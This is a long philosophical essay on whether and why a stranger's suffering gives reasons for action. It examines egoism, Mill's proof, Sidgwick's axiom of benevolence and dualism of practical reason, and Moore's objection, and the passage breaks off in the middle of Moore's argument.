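# Why Another Person's Suffering Should Matter to You: The Search for a Ground of Impartial Concern

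## What is being asked when we ask why others' suffering matters

Most people believe that they should care about the suffering of others, including strangers. Moral philosophers ask what, if anything, justifies this belief. Why should a stranger's pain give you a reason to act, and should it count as much to you as your own? Plato's *Republic* already contains a version of the question. Readers often take the ancient Greeks to hold that caring about others is part of living well oneself. Immanuel Kant and the utilitarians appealed to impartial reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* groups David Hume, Adam Smith and Arthur Schopenhauer together as philosophers who appealed to sympathy.

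Suppose you are waiting for a train late one evening. A stranger is sitting on the station floor with a kidney stone, in too much pain to talk properly, and his phone is dead. You could call an ambulance and wait with him until it comes. You would miss your train, but there is another in half an hour. Nearly everyone thinks you have a reason to call. It is harder to say what that reason is, and harder still to explain it to someone who denies that there is one.

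### The terms

The man's *welfare* is how well his life goes for him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains the word, it covers only what is good for him in the end, so it includes being out of pain but not the ambulance, which is good for him only as a means. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare consists in pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of goods that are good for you whether you want them or not, but a night of agony lowers it on nearly every account. The Stoics, who denied that bodily pain is bad for the sufferer, are the famous exception. Welfare is also different from excellence. A scholar might devote his life to keeping *Ulysses* in readers' hands because he thinks it a supreme achievement, without caring how any reader's life goes.

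Suffering *matters intrinsically* if it matters for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Suppose you call the ambulance because the railway company pays a reward for it. The man gets the same help, but you have treated his pain as a means to the money, and without the reward you would have caught your train. Concern for others can exist alongside other motives. A driver who slows down near a school for the children's sake, and also to stay out of court, is still acting for the children's sake. Concern for others also need not involve sacrifice. Someone too ill to use a theatre ticket, who rings the box office so that a stranger can have the seat, acts purely for the stranger's benefit and gives up nothing.

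Now suppose that the man on the floor is your brother, and that you call because he is your brother. You may be acting wholly for his sake, so his suffering does matter to you intrinsically. Yet there is something in your reason that another passenger could not share, since he is not their brother. Philosophers mark this with the distinction between agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons, which Thomas Nagel drew in 1970 and Derek Parfit later named. Nagel's method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out, is to write down the general principle behind a reason and check whether the person who has the reason turns up again in the condition. For the station, the two principles would be:

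- If an act will relieve *someone's* pain, then any person *p* has a reason to do it.
- If an act will relieve the pain of *p's brother*, then *p* has a reason to do it.

A reason of the first sort is *agent-neutral*, because everyone on the platform has it. A reason of the second sort is *agent-relative*, because stating it requires referring to the person who has it. Agent-relative reasons need not be selfish. They include the reason to keep a promise because you made it, and a parent's reason to look after her own children.

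*Impartial concern* means giving equal weight to equal welfare, whether it is yours or someone else's. Impartiality alone requires less. In Bernard Gert's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) adopts as a starting point, a person is impartial toward a group, in some respect, if it makes no difference to her actions which members gain or lose by them. A commuter who steps over every sick stranger is impartial among sick strangers. Impartial concern also gives weight to each person's suffering and includes you in the group. It does not require equal treatment. If you have a headache and a stranger has a kidney stone, the one strong painkiller goes to the stranger. If you both have equally bad kidney stones, the fact that one is yours does not settle who gets the painkiller.

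Some philosophers use "impartial" for a weaker requirement, that the same rules should apply to everyone. Imagine a lifeguard who can swim north to a small group that includes her friend, or south to a larger group of strangers. The weaker requirement lets her save her friend, provided that any lifeguard in her place may do the same, whereas impartial concern gives the friendship no weight of its own.

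### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks why the man's pain should matter to you might be asking any of these:

1. Do people in fact care about others for their own sake?
2. Do they have a reason to?
3. Is someone who does not care making a mistake, and if so, of what kind?
4. Must the concern be equal?

The question of fact belongs to psychology. *Psychological egoism* is the theory that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare, so that you would call the ambulance only to spare yourself guilt, say, or the sight of him. People who feel more empathy help more, and the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues tested egoistic explanations of this finding one at a time. If the helpers wanted relief from their own distress, an easy way to escape it should have reduced the helping, but it did not. If they feared what others would think, secrecy should have reduced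 it, but it did not. Telling subjects that few others had volunteered should have made refusing feel less shameful, but the results of that test did not support egoism either. An egoist can reply that the subjects did not believe that leaving the room would end their distress. On the whole, though, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) is right that the experiments count strongly against the theory.

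Even if psychological egoism were shown to be false, that would not settle whether people have a *reason* to care. A reason here is a consideration that counts in favour of an act. The reason to call the ambulance is presumably *pro tanto*, meaning that it can be outweighed, as it might be if calling meant leaving a small child alone beside the track. People care about many things, such as football clubs and old grudges, and psychology can explain why they care without showing that anything counts in favour of caring. Likewise, even if everyone on the platform were heartless, the man's pain might still give them a reason to help.

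The question about equality is easy to overlook because helping the man at the station would delay you by only half an hour. You could count his pain at a hundredth of your own and still find that it outweighs the delay. To learn whether you think it counts equally, you would have to consider a case where helping him would cause you as much pain as he is in now. Many people who are sure that they should make the call are not at all sure what equal concern would require of them in that case, or whether they accept it.

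The word "ought" is also ambiguous, since what you *morally* ought to do seems to differ from what you ought to do *all things considered*. Somebody can grant that morality requires her to make the call and still ask why she should do what morality requires. Rational egoists hold that a person ought to do an act if and only if, and because, it maximizes her own welfare, but they can agree with everyone else about what morality requires. H. A. Prichard thought that the only genuine "ought" was the moral one and that other uses of the word gave advice about means to ends. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, wrote that "as a rational being I am bound to aim at good generally", and his readers still dispute whether he meant bound morally or bound by all the reasons a person has. An argument that establishes only the moral "ought" does not show someone willing to be immoral that she ought,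 all things considered, to do what morality requires.

### The indifferent agent

The question about mistakes requires us to imagine an *indifferent agent*, who is informed and clear-headed but counts the suffering of others for nothing. She sees the man on the floor and knows what a kidney stone feels like, perhaps because she has had one. She is sober, is not deceiving herself, and makes no errors in reasoning, yet she steps around him and catches her train. She is indifferent rather than cruel, because a cruel person would take an interest in his pain.

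Many people feel that someone indifferent to others' suffering has missed something, and not merely that they dislike her. In *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss*, Sharon Street (2016) described the Holy Grail of secular metaethics as an account of exactly what mistake a person would be making if she "contemplated the suffering of others and saw it as counting for nothing". Street wanted the account to leave nothing mysterious and to be convincing to people who have never studied philosophy. She hopes to find it in a problem that she thinks every agent faces, the eventual loss of whatever they love.

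Atiq (2025), in *Knowledge by acquaintance & impartial virtue*, sorts the traditional accounts of the indifferent person's mistake by the philosophers who inspired them. The Platonist says she cannot see facts about the good. The Kantian says she contradicts something she has to believe in order to act at all. The Hobbesian says she has misjudged her own interests, because a life without regard for others goes badly. But even if the Hobbesian is right, another person's pain would matter to her only as a means to her own good. Atiq objects that all these accounts tend to convince only people who already think morality important, so they are poorly suited to persuading her. Atiq suggests instead that she lacks a kind of knowledge, the kind one has of a pain by feeling it.

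She may also be making no mistake. We can call her callous, avoid her, and teach our children not to be like her without thinking that she has got anything wrong. Simon Blackburn, who traces ethics to sentiment, regards the wish to refute such people as a noble dream that decent behaviour does not depend on. Shemmer (2016), in *Objectivity and Idolatry*, a reply to Street, goes further and argues that wishful thinking explains the belief in objective moral demands at least as well as their truth does, and that philosophers have therefore spent an irrational amount of effort trying to vindicate them. This is a fair warning against searching too hard or accepting an answer too readily, but it does not show that there is nothing to find, since what people wish were true sometimes is true.

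Showing her that she has made a mistake, whatever it is, is a different task from getting her to call the ambulance. A smoker may accept the whole case against smoking and still light another cigarette. Atiq insists on the same distinction. It answers the objection that no argument ever made a heartless person kind, because the arguments for concern could be sound even if that is true.

### Five steps, and where doubt can enter

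It helps to break the way from self-concern to full impartial concern into steps:

1. My suffering gives me a reason to relieve it.
2. Your suffering gives you a reason to relieve yours.
3. Your suffering gives me some reason to relieve it too, for its own sake.
4. It gives me as much reason as anyone's equal suffering, mine included.
5. Such reasons add up across people.

The list starts with one's own case because self-concern seems to need no defence, though it can be doubted. Even asking why your own good should give you a reason to do anything can seem misguided. On the instrumental theory of rationality, people ought to do whatever best satisfies their preferences, so a kidney stone gives you a reason to seek relief only because you want the pain to stop. Someone indifferent to a stranger's pain has no such wish, and so lacks that reason to relieve it. Nihilists about practical reason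 think that nobody has a reason to do anything, including relieve their own pain.

If my pain gives me a reason because of what it is like, then your pain, which is like that for you, gives you a reason too. This is hard to deny, but it establishes very little. The philosopher Jamie Buckland stresses that the universality of reasons is merely logical. I can infer from it what reasons other people would have in circumstances like mine, but it doesn't constrain what I choose. A chess player can see that her opponent would be wise to castle and still hope that he doesn't. Similarly, the indifferent agent can agree that the man on the floor has every reason to want an ambulance and still walk past him.

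The egoist rejects step 3. She can admit that the pain is bad *for* him but deny that it is bad without reference to anyone's point of view. Her opponents may try to argue from the first two steps to the third, or they may hold that the third needs no such argument. A. C. Ewing pointed out how strange the egoist's position is, since she has to deny that a child's being about to drown is, by itself, any reason to save the child. Alison Hills has suggested that we may simply start from the claim that we have a reason to help whether or not it serves our own interests. An egoist will object that this assumes the point in dispute, and she will be right that it gives her no independent reason to change her mind, but the rest of us may still be justified in believing the claim.

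Accepting that the stranger's pain gives you some reason to relieve it does not commit you to step 4. Common sense mostly supports a position in between, where you have a duty to help that lapses when the burden becomes too great, and each adult is in charge of her own life first. Nagel, the philosopher most associated with the impersonal standpoint, wrote in 2023 that we must grant that everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe. He then asked whether that point of view should dominate practical reasoning, or whether the fact that each person has her own life to lead carries independent weight. You can therefore agree that the man matters exactly as much as you do and still doubt that you have as much reason to relieve his pain as your own.

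The doubt about step 5 is different. John Taurek imagined a rescuer who can save either one person or five, but not both. Most people think it obvious that she should save the five. Taurek's view was also impartial, but he thought that the losses of separate people do not add up to a larger loss. He thought the rescuer would show each person equal respect by tossing a coin, which gives everyone an even chance.

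These steps help locate disagreements, but they are not a proof in which each step follows from the last, and many philosophers do not reason this way. Some who give sympathy the central role reach step 3 directly. They hold that the man's suffering rightly calls for compassion, much as a death calls for grief, and that it is a mistake to look for a further reason. Consequentialists, who judge acts by the good and bad they bring about, often reverse the order. On their view, your own welfare should concern you because it is *someone's* welfare, so equal concern comes first and self-concern is one instance of it. Rejecting step 1 as listed therefore does not refute them.

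Those who go directly to step 3 or step 4 often claim that that step is *self-evident*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priorism in Moral Epistemology* defines a self-evident proposition as one that is evident to anyone who understands it. Understanding it justifies you in believing it, and you need not infer it from anything else. Very few truths are like that. A doctor needs a scan to know that a man has a kidney stone, and Euclid needed a proof to know that there is no largest prime number. So if step 3 is not self-evident, it may still be true, but its defenders need an argument or some other kind of support. If they found none, that would disappoint them and give the indifferent agent some encouragement, but it would not prove her right.

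A proposition can also be self-evident without being obvious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intuitionism in Ethics*, substantive moral truths may take some effort to see, which is why people can disagree about a proposition that is self-evident. So if the indifferent agent doesn't see that the man's pain gives her a reason to stop, that does not refute someone who claims to know it just from understanding it. Still, she understands the words as well as anyone, and anyone who claims this owes some explanation of why she doesn't see it.

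## Sidgwick's axiom of benevolence and whether it is self-evident

John Stuart Mill wanted to support concern for everyone's happiness without appealing to self-evident truths. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, he thought that what people call moral intuitions are mostly the effects of upbringing, and he described the theory behind them as "the great intellectual support of false doctrines and bad institutions". His own argument for utilitarianism starts from the observation that people want to be happy. Sidgwick (1907), in the *Methods of Ethics*, accepted Mill's conclusion but argued that reaching it from that observation requires an intuition.

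### Mill's proof

The argument takes up a few lines in chapter 4 of Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill concedes that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary way. The only evidence that something is desirable, he says, is that people desire it, and each person desires her own happiness. He concludes that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is "therefore, a good to the aggregate of all persons".

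If each person's happiness is a good to her, we have roughly steps 1 and 2, which concern only each person's reasons to relieve her own suffering. A utilitarian needs more, since she thinks that everyone ought to aim at the happiness of all. Critics accuse Mill of reaching that conclusion by a *fallacy of composition*, the mistake of assuming that what is true of each part is true of the whole. Every suitcase in a luggage van is useful to the passenger who packed it, but it does not follow that the whole vanload is useful to each passenger, and there is no extra passenger, the aggregate, for it to be useful to. Sidgwick made a similar point about desires. If Ann wants Ann's happiness and Ben wants Ben's, it does not follow that anyone wants the happiness of both, and a collection of individuals cannot have a desire that none of them has. The argument therefore does not reach step 3.

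Henry Jones wrote to Mill about the sentence. Mill replied on 13 June 1868, in a letter printed in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVI*, that he had meant only that since A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, "the sum of all these goods must be a good". He had not meant that every human being's happiness is a good to every other, though he thought it would be in a good state of society and education.

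This clears Mill of the crude fallacy, but it creates another problem. In the book A's happiness is a good *to A*, while in the letter it is simply a good. If he still means that it is good for A, then the sum is a collection of things that are good for different people, and A can ask why the rest should matter to her. If he means that it is simply good, then B may well have a reason to promote it, but Mill has assumed step 3 without proving it. By speaking of a sum, he also assumes step 5. Taurek, who denied that the losses of separate people add up, could also deny that their gains do.

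The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a more modest reading, on which everyone's striving for happiness is *evidence* that happiness is valuable, whoever has it. Promoting everyone's happiness is then at least not unreasonable, and a person who thinks that only her own happiness gives her reasons has to say what is special about it. The encyclopedia concedes that this does not show that each of us has most reason to promote the general good. The egoist can also reply that the evidence fits her view equally well, since people mostly strive for their own happiness, as we would expect if each person's happiness were a good only to that person.

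### Sidgwick's repair

Sidgwick thought that only an intuition could fill the gap, and he looked for one among the principles that seem self-evident. The first he found was a principle of justice. It cannot be right for A to treat B in a way that would be wrong if B did the same to A, merely because they are two different people. Sidgwick thought this self-evident but admitted that it does little more than put the burden of proof on someone who treats others in ways she would complain of herself. The indifferent agent can satisfy this principle. If she steps around the man on the station floor and is willing to say that he would do nothing wrong by stepping around her, she has treated the two cases alike.

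The next principle was prudence. A person's good on the whole is made up of what is good for her at different times, and Sidgwick held that she has no reason to care less about one time merely because it comes later. You may prefer a pleasure today to a slightly greater one next year because you might not live to enjoy the second, but not just because it is later.

He then reached benevolence by a parallel route. As we form the idea of one person's good on the whole by adding up the goods of different times, so we form the idea of universal good by adding up the goods of all individuals, including all sentient ones. Sidgwick's argument has two premises:

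1. From the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other.
2. A rational being is bound to aim at good generally, so far as she can bring it about, and not merely at some part of it.

From these he inferred the maxim of benevolence, that each person is morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as her own, except where she impartially judges it to be smaller or is less able to know what it is or bring it about.

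The first premise alone would not persuade an egoist. She can agree that her good matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe, but reply that she does not live from that point of view. The second premise is that she ought to aim at good wherever it is, which gives step 3. The first premise then rules out giving her own good extra weight, which is step 4. Step 5 comes in earlier, with the idea that the goods of individuals add up to a whole. Sidgwick did not argue for that idea separately, and someone like Taurek could accept a version of the first premise while denying that there is any such total.

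The parallel with prudence makes the argument attractive. If it is irrational to favour the person you are on Monday over the person you will be on Friday merely because Monday comes first, it can seem just as arbitrary to favour one person over another merely because that person is you. In *Sidgwick on Consequentialism and Deontology*, Thomas Hurka doubts that the parallel adds any support. He imagines someone who argues that your pleasures are only part of a whole that also includes your pains, so it would be irrational to promote only the pleasures. We reject this because we do not think that whole is what matters, and an egoist can say the same of the whole that contains everybody. We would already have to know whether benevolence is true to know which parts deserve equal regard.

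Benevolence therefore has to be convincing in its own right, and Sidgwick thought it was. The principle that he ought not to prefer his own smaller good to someone else's greater good seemed to him as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals. "I ought to keep my promises" did not seem as evident to him. He thought it might be true, but on reflection he wanted a reason for it.

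### Four tests

Seeming evident to Sidgwick is not the same as being self-evident, and he knew this. He laid down four conditions that would together give a proposition the highest certainty attainable, and which the premises of any trustworthy argument must at least approximately meet. In Sidgwick's order:

1. Its terms are clear and precise.
2. Careful reflection confirms that it is self-evident.
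3. It is consistent with the other propositions that we accept as self-evident.
4. Other competent judges do not deny it.

The second condition is odd, because if reflection can establish that a proposition is self-evident, the other conditions seem unnecessary. Hurka suggests that Sidgwick meant *apparent* self-evidence. Reflection can confirm that you really do seem to see the truth of something, rather than merely wishing it were true, but you might still be wrong, just as a straight stick can look bent.

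The axiom is unclear partly because it refers to greater and lesser goods, and so needs some measure of them. Sidgwick thought that happiness was the only ultimate good, but that was a separate claim with its own argument. He also doubted that anyone could compare even two of her own pleasures very exactly. And when the size of the population is not fixed, the axiom does not settle whether an impartial person should aim at the largest total of good or the highest average. These problems matter little when one person has a kidney stone and another has a headache. A worse problem is that the axiom is unclear about how strongly it binds us, and Hurka bases his main criticism on this.

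Sidgwick uses careful reflection to separate real intuitions from strong feelings and familiar rules that are mistaken for them. Feelings can mislead us because "Whatever we desire we are apt to pronounce desirable". Rules can mislead us because we have heard them so often. People know at a glance what good manners require, yet the only authority behind manners is the custom of polite society. The axiom of benevolence is unlikely to be a desire mistaken for an intuition, as hardly anyone has a strong natural urge to count a stranger's toothache equally with her own. It is harder to rule out the influence of a familiar rule. Sidgwick's readers had been hearing since childhood that they should love their neighbours as themselves, and the axiom may have seemed evident to them partly for that reason. Sidgwick could answer that he had examined an abstract principle about individuals and the whole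 they belong to, and not a commandment, but nobody else could check what went on in his mind when he did so.

The axiom fares worst on consistency, because Sidgwick was equally convinced of a claim that conflicts with it. He left that conflict to his final chapter.

Sidgwick requires agreement because truth is the same for everyone. If you and I contradict each other, one of us is wrong, and if I have no more reason to suspect your mind than mine, Sidgwick thinks I am left neutral for the time being. His evidence that others accepted the axiom was thin. The only philosophers he named were Samuel Clarke and Kant. He also claimed that a "plain man", asked whether it would be morally right to seek his own happiness at the cost of someone else's greater happiness, with no gain to anyone else, would unhesitatingly say no. Hurka notes that Sidgwick had not surveyed people's opinions, and cites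 Parfit's verdict that the claim is "simply false". Most people think, for example, that you may keep your window seat even if the passenger beside you would enjoy it slightly more.

Sidgwick's explanation for such opinions was that each of us does the most good by looking after mainly a few people close to us, so ordinary partiality is a sensible policy even for someone who cares equally about everyone. This may explain why partiality is a good habit, but not why people still think it is permissible in cases where it plainly does less good.

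The indifferent agent who understands the axiom and denies it is imaginary, so she is not evidence that any competent judge disagrees with us. But there are real egoists, some of them philosophers who have thought hard about the question. Sidgwick could set them aside because they have an interest in the answer. That would be a good reason to distrust someone who made an exception for herself alone, but it is a weaker reason to distrust an egoist who thinks everyone else ought to put themselves first too, since she gains nothing from other people acting on her theory and may lose by it.

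### Whether Sidgwick was fair to his rivals

Sidgwick used the four conditions mainly to reject other moral principles. *Deontologists* hold that some acts, such as breaking a promise, are wrong at least partly for reasons other than how much good they do. Sidgwick observed that everyone agrees we ought to keep promises as long as the rule is left vague. To make it precise, we must decide whether a promise still binds us when the person we made it to has died, or when circumstances have changed so much that keeping it would do harm. Once we write the answers into the rule, it becomes complicated, people disagree about it, and it no longer seems evident. The vague rule fails the first condition, and the precise rule fails the second and fourth.

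Hurka accuses Sidgwick of applying a double standard, and David Phillips makes a similar charge in *Sidgwickian Ethics* (2011). Hurka relies on W. D. Ross's later distinction between what you ought to do *other things equal* and what you ought to do *all things considered*. In Ross's example, you have promised to meet a friend and come upon an accident whose victims need your help. You ought to help them, because that duty is weightier. The promise still counts, so you should feel some compunction and may owe your friend something to make up for breaking it. The two duties do not contradict each other, so the conflict between them is not evidence against either.

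The same distinction divides the axiom of benevolence into two:

- *Other things equal*, you ought to prefer another's greater good to your own lesser good.
- *All things considered*, you ought always to do whatever produces the most good for everyone.

The first version can fairly be said to seem evident and to command agreement. Even Kant could accept it and add that benevolence never permits a lie. But it is too weak to establish utilitarianism. The second version is strong enough, but Kant plainly rejected it, and so do most people, because it would permit killing one innocent person for slightly greater benefits to others. Hurka concludes that Sidgwick had the first version in mind when he called the axiom evident and the second when he drew conclusions from it, which is what he had accused the deontologists of doing.

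Anthony Skelton and Robert Shaver defend Sidgwick by suggesting that he needed only the weaker version of the axiom, together with the result of his long argument against deontology. If no other principle is self-evident, nothing is left to outweigh benevolence. Hurka answers that utilitarianism would then rest partly on eleven chapters of disputable argument, which can hardly make it certain. He adds that two principles that hold only other things equal could never have contradicted each other in the way that troubled Sidgwick.

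A different defence takes the axiom to say only what to aim at when you are promoting good. It forbids you to give your own good extra weight, but leaves open whether other duties, such as keeping promises, limit what you may do for the sake of the total. This reading fits the maxim's wording and explains how Sidgwick could count Kant as an ally. As for the double standard, Sidgwick required only that premises approximately meet his conditions, so he could prefer benevolence because it came closer to meeting them than the rule about promises did. Not knowing which of two people is in more pain is also different from not knowing whether a promise to a dead man binds you at all. The second doubt is about the moral rule itself, so it gives us some reason to wonder whether we saw the rule's truth as clearly as we thought.

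This defence is the most promising on the question of concern for others, because that question does not depend on whether we may lie or kill for the greater good. Read this way, the axiom amounts to step 4 and avoids the objection from killing. The objection from the passenger in the window seat remains, because even the weaker reading requires him to count his neighbour's enjoyment equally with his own, and many thoughtful people deny that he must. Far fewer deny that his neighbour's enjoyment counts for *something*, so step 3 passes Sidgwick's test of agreement much better than step 4.

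### How the egoist escapes the proof

Sidgwick said he addressed his argument to the egoist, and in his final chapter he explained how she can avoid it. The argument works against an egoist who says that her happiness is simply good, or in Sidgwick's terms that it is a part of universal good as well as the rational end for her. If it is good in that sense, so is everyone else's, and she has no ground for aiming only at her own. But she can instead say only that it is rational *for her* to pursue her own happiness, and rational for you to pursue yours.

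If an egoist claims only that her own happiness is her ultimate end, Sidgwick saw no way to prove her wrong, since he thought the distinction between one individual and another was real and fundamental. He thought the only rational way left to persuade her was to show that she would be happiest if she aimed at the happiness of all. This would give her a reason to relieve a stranger's pain, but only as a means to her own happiness. G. E. Moore later replied that the egoist's position contradicts itself.

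The egoist has avoided Sidgwick's proof but has not refuted his axiom, which is supposed to be self-evident whatever premises she accepts. If benevolence had been the only principle Sidgwick was sure of, he could have said that she fails to see something true. But he could not say this in good conscience, because he saw the force of her view himself. He wrote that even someone who finds benevolence self-evident may hold that it is irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end, a view "which I myself hold".

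### One painkiller and two principles

Suppose you are back at the station, and snow has closed the roads until morning. You now have a kidney stone too, exactly as painful as the stranger's. You have one dose of a drug that will completely stop the pain for whichever of you takes it. Without it, your pain will last three hours and his will last five. He does not know that you have the drug, and you will never see him again.

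| | Your pain | His pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| You keep the drug | none | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| You give it to him | 3 hours | none | 3 hours |

Benevolence requires you to give him the drug, since his five hours outweigh your three, but self-interest requires you to keep it. The axiom of prudence, as Sidgwick first put it, does not require you to keep the drug, because it only forbids favouring one time in your life over another. Hurka argues that Sidgwick must also have meant that you ought to seek your own greatest good, since otherwise nothing would have conflicted with benevolence.

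Perhaps you would feel guilty if you kept the drug. If the guilt were as bad as half an hour of the pain, keeping the drug would still be in your interest, because it would spare you three hours of pain. If the guilt were worse than three hours of the pain, both principles would favour giving the drug away. But some people would feel very little guilt, and Sidgwick concluded that the law, other people's opinions and one's own conscience do not always make it worthwhile to do one's duty.

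Skelton, in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, describes the resulting *dualism of practical reason* as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are "coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality". Neither has authority over the other. Sidgwick called the relation between them "the profoundest problem in Ethics" (quoted in Roberts, *A Fundamental Contradiction in Sidgwick's The Methods of Ethics*).

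Sidgwick thought a God who rewarded duty would solve the problem. If you could expect to be repaid in an afterlife for your three hours, you would lose nothing by handing over the drug. According to Hurka, Moore and C. D. Broad found this baffling. The egoist would still give up the drug for the reward and the benevolent person for the stranger, so the two theories would agree that the act was right but still disagree about why.

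Sidgwick's suggestion makes more sense if the conviction that troubled him was weaker than egoism. An egoist thinks that the stranger's pain gives you no reason to act, apart from its effects on you. Sidgwick claims only that it is irrational to *sacrifice* your happiness. You can consistently believe both this and that you ought to aim at everyone's good. Together, though, the two principles imply that aiming at everyone's good never requires you to sacrifice your happiness overall. The painkiller example seems to show that it sometimes does, unless something makes up the loss later. On this reading, the axiom of benevolence is consistent with its rival in theory, but in the world as we find it we cannot always obey both.

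Sidgwick found it as clear as anything in arithmetic or geometry that he ought to do what is best for everyone. He looked for a similar intuition that virtue is always rewarded and did not find one. He wanted it to be true, but he noted how many human desires end in disappointment. He thought it would be harder to reject such an assumption in ethics if the sciences also rest on assumptions that we accept only because our other beliefs would not be coherent without them, but he left that question to general philosophy. Later philosophers have tried to settle the conflict between benevolence and self-interest by asking which of the two convictions evolution would have given us whether or not it was true.

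Sidgwick did not think we should give up morality if we found no solution. In most cases duty and self-interest agree, and we would still have decisive reason to do our duty. Where they conflict, practical reason would be "divided against itself" and would not move us either way. Whether you gave the stranger the drug would then depend on which of your non-rational impulses, such as sympathy or self-love, happened to be stronger.

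## Rational egoism and the charge that it is arbitrary

A *rational egoist* would say that you ought to keep the painkiller and leave the stranger to his five hours of pain, even if you feel that doing so is giving in to temptation. Sidgwick could neither refute this view nor dismiss it, and how much his dualism of practical reason should trouble anyone depends on how good the case for egoism is.

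The rational egoist holds that, all things considered, a person ought to do an act if and only if, and because, it maximizes her own welfare. This applies to everybody, so a stranger ought to maximize his own welfare just as the egoist ought to maximize hers. The word "because" is also essential. Imagine a world in which the most generous act always left the giver best off. An egoist and a generous person would do the same things there, but the egoist would still think those things were worth doing only because they benefited her.

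This view is easily confused with three others. Suppose your strongest desire tonight is for the stranger to be out of pain, but giving him the drug would leave you worse off, even counting the satisfaction of helping.

| Theory | Subject | Giving him the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological egoism | what people ultimately aim at | if you do it, you must be aiming at some benefit to yourself |
| Ethical egoism | what people morally ought to do | morally wrong |
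| Rational egoism | what people ought to do, all things considered | a mistake, whatever morality requires |
| Instrumental theory | what people ought to do, all things considered | what you ought to do, since it best satisfies your preferences |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the conflict between rational egoism and the instrumental theory as a major problem for the egoist. Part of egoism's appeal comes from confusing what is best for you with what you most want. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends may be doing what he most wants, in which case he acts rationally on the instrumental theory, but the egoist has to say that he made a mistake. The egoist can reply that the instrumental theory is just as awkward for a utilitarian, who thinks that someone with no interest in charity still ought to give.

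An ethical egoist could hardly resent you for cheating her if it was in your interest, since on her view you did nothing wrong. Some philosophers doubt that such a view counts as a moral theory at all. A rational egoist avoids this dispute by making no claims about what is moral.

The rational egoist need not be a brute, or even self-indulgent. She needs friends, and people who will believe her promises, so she usually has reason to keep her word. She will get up early for a job she hates if it will leave her better off in the end. But she has no reason to be decent when the other person can neither repay her nor retaliate, as with the stranger, who will never know that you had the drug.

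The egoist accepts the first two of the five steps from self-concern to impartial concern, since those two involve only each person's reasons to relieve her own suffering. She rejects step 3, that the stranger's pain gives you some reason to relieve it too, and therefore steps 4 and 5, which depend on it. But she accepts something like step 5 within a single life, since she adds up the goods of different years to work out what would be best for her overall.

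### What there is to say for it

If someone is having a tooth out and explains that she will be better off without it, nobody asks why that matters. If she gives up a Saturday to help a stranger move house and explains that *he* will be better off for it, a friend could sensibly ask why that is her concern. The egoist thinks that only the explanation about the tooth gives a real reason.

At most, though, the contrast shows that a person's own welfare gives her *a* reason, which hardly anyone disputes. Shaver (2022) reports in *The Decline of Egoism* that Ewing suspected egoism had won followers because philosophers like to bring all of ethics under one principle. When they find a principle that obviously supplies good reasons, Ewing thought, they are tempted to make it supply all of them.

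Egoists can also point out that many people have shared their view. *Parfit's P* quotes a remark in which Parfit says he believes most people had accepted the theory for more than two thousand years. Shaver, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, is more doubtful. Some of the philosophers who tied morality to self-interest were asking what would move people to behave well, and many assumed that God rewarded virtue, so it is not clear what they would have said without that assumption.

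Sidgwick called the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental". He inferred that each person is concerned with the quality of their own existence in an important sense in which they are not concerned with anyone else's, and he did not see how to prove that the distinction should make no difference to a person's ultimate end. Readers disagree about the passage's purpose. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Sidgwick's The Methods of Ethics*, takes him to be arguing from the distinction to egoism, but Shaver (2020) rejects that reading in *Sidgwick's Distinction Passage*.

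If the egoist's appeal to the separateness of persons is a direct argument, it starts from the facts that you have your own history and memories, and that you feel your own pain but only hear about the stranger's. Utilitarians accept these facts. When they say the drug should go to whoever would otherwise suffer longer, they mean a particular, separate person. To get from these facts to an "ought", we would have to add that each individual ought to look after only herself, which is the claim that needs support.

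Shaver thinks that Sidgwick had Schopenhauer in mind. Schopenhauer held that people only appear to be separate and are in reality one self. If he was right, someone who leaves the stranger in pain to spare herself has misunderstood who is suffering. On Shaver's reading, Sidgwick insisted that there really are two people on the platform, which an egoist needs to be true but a utilitarian can also accept.

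Sidgwick may instead have meant that a person's own point of view is no more arbitrary than the point of view of the universe. It is then hard to see why only these two should avoid the charge of arbitrariness. People also belong to families, countries and a species, and Sidgwick thought it arbitrary to stop at any of those. If your own point of view is special because you are an individual, your family's could be special because you are a member of it. The universal point of view might be special because it draws no lines between people, but by that standard your own looks more arbitrary than your family's.

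The separateness of persons gives the egoist a defence, though not a positive argument. When you have a tooth out, the person who suffers is the same person who is later free of toothache, but when you give away the drug, you get nothing back for your three hours of pain. So your willingness to accept a smaller pain at the dentist to prevent a larger one doesn't by itself show that you should give away the drug. Sidgwick claimed little more than this, since he said only that he did not see how to prove the distinction between persons irrelevant.

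### Moore's contradiction

Moore thought that he could prove it. Moore (1903), in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*, called Sidgwick's conclusion that egoism is rational "absurd", and argued roughly as follows:

1. The egoist says that her own happiness is the ultimate rational end *for her*.
2. Nothing can be an ultimate rational end unless it is truly good in itself.
3. Whatever is truly good in itself is part of universal good, and everyone has an equal reason to pursue it.
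4. So everyone has an equal reason to pursue her happiness.

The rational egoist says that each person's own happiness is the only ultimate end for that person. Moore concluded that the egoist must regard each person's happiness as the sole good, but there cannot be more than one sole good.

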